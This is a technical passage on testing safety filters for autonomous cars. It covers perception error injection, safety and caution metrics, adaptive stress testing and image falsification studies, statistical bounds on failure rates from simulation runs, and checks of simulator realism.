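Five of the six types of perception error significantly raised the odds of a collision. The exception, errors in distance, reduced the smallest gap between vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Phantom vehicles were among the five, so false detections are a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

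In some runs an error lasted until the end, while in others the software injected it at random, independently in each 14.5-millisecond cycle. The second setting is unrealistically mild for missed vehicles because, even at the highest probability of 50%, a vehicle would rarely disappear for more than a tenth of a second. Darkness or fog can hide a pedestrian for several seconds. A test of a safety filter should vary both how long an error lasts and how often it occurs.

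In a conformance test of the RSS distance, the vehicle ahead brakes at exactly the assumed maximum deceleration when the gap is smallest. In a degradation test, it brakes harder than assumed. The simulated road users need to react to the car under test, because a driver replayed from a recording cannot cut in on a car that has left its recorded path.

**Unsafe starts.** No filter can prevent a collision from every state outside the safe set, so a fair test compares the result with the best possible outcome. If the car starts 18 m from the obstacle, the best possible outcome is an impact at 3 m/s. Some software may pass on the nominal command when the optimisation has no solution, and the car could then hit the obstacle at 15 m/s. A test that only counts collisions would score both impacts the same.

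The filter has to log every cycle in which its optimisation finds no admissible action, including those in which it relaxes a constraint and continues. In the roundabout experiment, every collision under a one-step filter followed such a cycle, so counting these cycles can reveal a weakness before a collision occurs.

A car whose filter makes no allowance for delay would hit the stopped obstacle at 7.2 m/s with the shorter of the two delays that Nascimento and colleagues used, and at 10.2 m/s with the longer one. Simulated delays should also vary within a run, since an overloaded computer is most likely to fall behind in crowded scenes.

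After testing each failure alone, engineers also need to test failures in combination, because they can share a cause. Rain, for example, reduces the road's grip and degrades the camera image.

### What to measure

Collisions are too rare, and counting them is too crude, for the count to be the only measure. Impact speed shows how severe a collision was. Exits from the safe set identify runs that avoided a collision only by luck. The smallest distance and the shortest time to collision show how close a run came to one, and the number of fallback manoeuvres shows how often the filter had to override the nominal controller.

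Each of these measures needs to be paired with a measure of excessive caution, because a car could score perfectly on safety by never moving. The junction study recorded crossing safely, crashing and waiting forever as separate outcomes. Other useful measures are hard braking that the actual scene did not require, collisions from behind, and journey time.

Averages over a run can mislead when a failure ends the run early. On snow, the controllers that slid off the road averaged about 0.06 m from the lane centre, compared with 0.20 m for VLM-CASE, which completed every run. Yang and colleagues explain that the failed runs stopped when the car left the lane, so the averages for those runs mostly cover the easy driving beforehand.

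### A directed search for crashes the car is responsible for

Random traffic seldom produces the combination of events that makes a good controller fail, so falsification methods search for it. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls everything around the car and receives a reward for causing a failure in the most plausible way.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tested a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk. In each time step, the algorithm chooses how a pedestrian accelerates and how wrong the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed are. The car responds, the simulator advances one step, and the algorithm receives a reward:

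- 0 if the car and the pedestrian collide
- −10,000 − 1,000·D if the run ends without a collision, where D is the distance between them
- −M in every other step, where M measures how unusual the chosen movements and errors are

The total is highest for a collision that requires little unusual behaviour. Over many runs, reinforcement learning finds choices that lead to one.

This reward is flawed because it gives the maximum score when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. Corso and colleagues therefore used RSS to judge the car's behaviour. Let f be the share of time steps in which the car fails to make the proper response. In the revised reward, a collision counts only if f exceeds a chosen threshold, and f replaces the distance D in the penalty for runs without such a collision. The printed formula subtracts f, which would steer the search away from improper driving. This is probably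 a misprint, since the accompanying explanation implies the opposite.

The researchers trained one search with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original reward, but it had behaved improperly in every collision found with the RSS reward. In most of those, improper behavior took up more than a quarter of the run. In one example, measurement errors caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

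A second change rewarded collisions that differed from those already found. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, both searches returned 25 failures. Coming closer than half a metre also counted as a failure.

| Failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

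The original search found the same unavoidable event 25 times. The pedestrian still caused most of the failures in the more varied set. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

For a car whose filter enforces RSS, this search is a conformance test when the algorithm may use only measurement errors within the stated bound and behaviour within the assumed limits. If the filter is correct, the search will find no failures. With wider limits, the search is a degradation test that finds the most plausible ways to break the assumptions.

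But a search that uses RSS to decide which crashes count as failures cannot find faults in RSS itself. In the motorway case where the vehicle ahead swerves aside and reveals a stationary car, the follower crashes without breaking an RSS rule, so the revised reward would not count the crash. Engineers should therefore also run the search with the original reward and examine the crashes in which the car followed the rules.

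### Finding the images that defeat an emergency brake

Searching through camera images is harder because almost all combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) avoid most of this search by first working out when the image matters.

They tested a simulated emergency brake in a car that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a neural network that decides whether the camera image contains a car. The starting speed can be anything up to 40 mph and the starting distance anything up to 60 m. The search has five steps:

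1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Repeat this with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting states that are safe with the perfect network and unsafe with the wrong one. Only there can the network's answer decide the outcome.
4. Generate road pictures for the distances in this region, varying the other vehicle's position and the brightness, and find those that the real network gets wrong.
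5. Run the complete system with these pictures and check whether the car crashes. If it does not, narrow the region and continue.

For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures that covered the possible positions and brightness levels more evenly than random choices would. The network AlexNet tended to miss vehicles between the two lanes. The table shows some of the resulting simulations. The robustness value is the smallest distance to the vehicle during the run, so a negative value means a collision.

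| Starting speed | Starting distance | Vehicle ahead | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Right side | +9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Middle of the road | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Left side | +12.41 |

Moving the vehicle sideways in the picture was enough to turn a crash into a safe stop, which is strong evidence that the network's mistake caused the crash. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle at 4.88 m, but this made no difference because the brake relies on radar at that range. A list of classification errors alone would not distinguish these cases.

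The crashes also suggest a weakness in the braking logic. From 25 mph (11.2 m/s), a car can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking at only 2.1 m/s². Even without the camera, a filter based on stopping distance would have had plenty of time to brake.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small network to recognise cows on the road, with 95% accuracy on validation images. They searched for misclassified images by varying the cow's position, its orientation and the amount of red in the picture. Despite the network's high validation accuracy, most of the misclassified images they ran in the driving simulator led to a collision with the cow.

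The method also suits safety filters. Its first step is close to a conformance test of perception, and its second shows the worst effect perception can have. But Dreossi and colleagues do not expect such a search to prove a system correct. A search that finds no failures may have missed one in a kind of image that nobody thought to vary.

### What a run of successes proves

Both searches look for failures deliberately, so they can't show how often failures happen. Estimating that rate requires independent runs drawn at random. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with n straight successes at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

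| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 198 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Numbers like these are manageable in simulation. Three million one-minute runs are 50,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 computers running in real time would finish in about two days. They could repeat the whole set after every software update, which no test fleet can do on the road.

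The first two rows correspond to VLM-CASE, which had no failures in 54 runs with a braking vehicle ahead and none in 198 runs overall. Neither bound applies to it, however, because each scenario was run three times. The 54 runs covered 18 scenarios, and the 198 runs covered 66. If the repeats of a scenario always end the same way, there are only 18 or 66 independent results, and the bounds rise to 15% and 4.4%.

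Even those figures would require scenarios drawn at random, but Yang and colleagues chose theirs from a grid, with one route on each of two maps and speeds in steps of 10 km/h. More repeats would show more precisely how the system performs on those routes at those speeds, but would not reveal a failure on a tighter bend. A fixed grid is good for comparing controllers under identical conditions, but it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for driving in general.

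Engineers can obtain a valid bound on the failure rate by freezing the software and drawing a new speed, road, gap and level of grip for every run from a stated distribution. The bound applies only to that distribution. If icy bends are rarer in the simulator than on the roads where the car will drive, the real failure rate can exceed the bound.

### Preventable collisions on 155 routes

Many simulated crashes are unavoidable, and counting them hides the differences between systems. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separated preventable from unpreventable collisions in a CARLA study that compared several ways of detecting objects in camera images. The paper's own method first examines the whole image at low resolution. It then places hypothetical objects in the scene and calculates where one would change the car's braking. It examines only those areas and the detections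 behind the current braking decision at high resolution.

The tests used 155 routes where the car has to brake for vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. Each route was run three times with different traffic, giving 465 runs per method. Separate software steered the car, and the same controller braked in every run. One version received exact positions from the simulator.

| Source of object positions | Required braking missed, per run | Unneeded hard braking, per run | Runs with a preventable collision |
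|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Image 512 pixels wide | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| Image 960 pixels wide | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Full image, 1,600 pixels wide | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| New method | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

The version with exact positions never failed to brake when required and never braked hard unnecessarily, so perception errors account for nearly all the failures in the rows below it. Every test of a safety filter should include such a run because it makes the other results much easier to interpret.

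The new method clearly reduced unneeded braking. Its advantage in avoiding collisions is less certain, because only the difference between 2 and 8 collisions was statistically significant. If the 465 runs were independent, 2 collisions would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1.4%, but three runs on the same route are not fully independent. Pham and colleagues say the experiment describes braking behaviour and does not measure driving safety.

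Unnecessary hard braking was hundreds of times as common as preventable collisions. A safety filter that used these detections would stop the car abruptly several times on every route, too often for passengers to accept.

The definition of a preventable collision also favours the car. It excludes all side and rear impacts, even though hard braking can cause rear impacts, as it did in the AlpaSim test of a separate emergency brake. It also excludes any collision in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds beforehand, where v is the speed in m/s. At 15 m/s, this limit is 2.9 seconds. If a stationary object comes into view 30 m ahead and the car doesn't brake, it hits the object after 2 seconds and the collision counts as unpreventable. But a car that began to brake at 6 m/s² after 0.4 seconds would have stopped in 24.75 m.

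Under RSS, the car is also not responsible for every collision it could have prevented. If another driver cuts in too closely, that driver is responsible, even if the car had time to brake and failed to. A test report should give both the number of preventable collisions and the number for which the car was responsible.

### Checking every image that a generator can produce

A simulated run shows the car each scene with only one combination of light, road texture and background. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (AAAI, 2026), Ma, Wu and colleagues test a sample of starting states but use a proof to cover variations in the scene's appearance. One of their examples is a lane-following car in the CARLA simulator.

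One method first trains a neural network to generate the camera image for a given position and heading. Ten additional numbers control everything else about the image. For each sampled starting state, verification software calculates limits on the steering commands that the controller could give for any values of these ten numbers. A model of the car's motion turns these commands into a range of possible next states, and the software repeats the calculation for that range. A starting state is verified if the car stays within 1 m of the lane centre in every possible state for a chosen number of steps.

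If the software verifies a share s of N random starts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of all starts that are safe is at least

s − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With the paper's values of N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is 3.0 percentage points, so the guarantee would be only 97% even if all 2,000 starts passed. The formula is needlessly cautious in that case, since the bound for runs without a failure gives 99.85%. Using the formula to guarantee a failure rate of one in a million would take almost two trillion starts.

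The method covers more variation in appearance than an ordinary test. An ordinary test with 2,000 starts checks 2,000 image sequences, while this method covers every sequence the generator could produce from those starts. Ma and colleagues also use the calculated limits to train the controller, and obtained better guarantees than they did with three earlier training methods.

The guarantee holds only if, for every real image, the generator can produce one that differs by no more than a fixed amount. The researchers checked this on images they had kept out of training, by searching for the ten numbers with which the generator best reproduced each one. The average error was small, but the proof requires a limit on the largest error, and a small average doesn't rule out a few images that the generator cannot reproduce. The lane-following images were also only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale, which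 may be enough to show a lane marking but would not show a distant pedestrian. Ma and colleagues name the low resolution as a limitation.

### Is the simulator realistic enough for perception?

Simulators reproduce braking and steering much better than they reproduce camera or lidar data. Hoss and colleagues conclude in their review of perception testing that real-world tests remain essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

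When Pham and colleagues shifted real camera images by a single pixel, too little for a person to notice, the controller's braking decision changed in about 1% of frames. The difference between a real street and a rendered one is far larger. For the CARLA test, the researchers also had to remove two learned components because they had trained them on real images. Simulators differ from one another too, and the obstacle detector that worked in CARLA failed in AlpaSim.

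Simulations can avoid this by giving the controller object positions with realistic errors instead of images. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes models of these errors, called perception error models, as a way to make simulations more faithful with little added effort. It adds that studies of driving policies usually assume ideal perception. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash also assumed that the car's sensors were ideal.

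An error model can be no more accurate than the measurements used to build it. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some models start from the objects actually present, so they can miss a real pedestrian but cannot add one that isn't there. Others learn from recorded data how errors persist over time, which matters because a filter can tolerate one bad frame more easily than fifty in a row.

Engineers can check a simulator by rebuilding real drives in it. They need a recording from the car and an accurate record of where everything was, for example from a second set of better sensors. They then run the same perception software on the real and simulated images, and compare how often it misses objects and how large its distance errors are. They should do this separately for each object class, distance and type of weather, because good agreement in daylight can hide poor agreement at night.

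Real and simulated drives are best compared by the filter's decisions. If the filter brakes at the same moments in both, differences between the images hardly matter. The one-pixel test could serve as a baseline, since even two almost identical images led to different decisions in about 1% of frames. If decisions on real and simulated images differ much more often than that, collision rates in the simulator are a poor guide to those on the road. Tests that use exact positions are unaffected, so the simulator can still reveal errors in the filter's mathematics and code.
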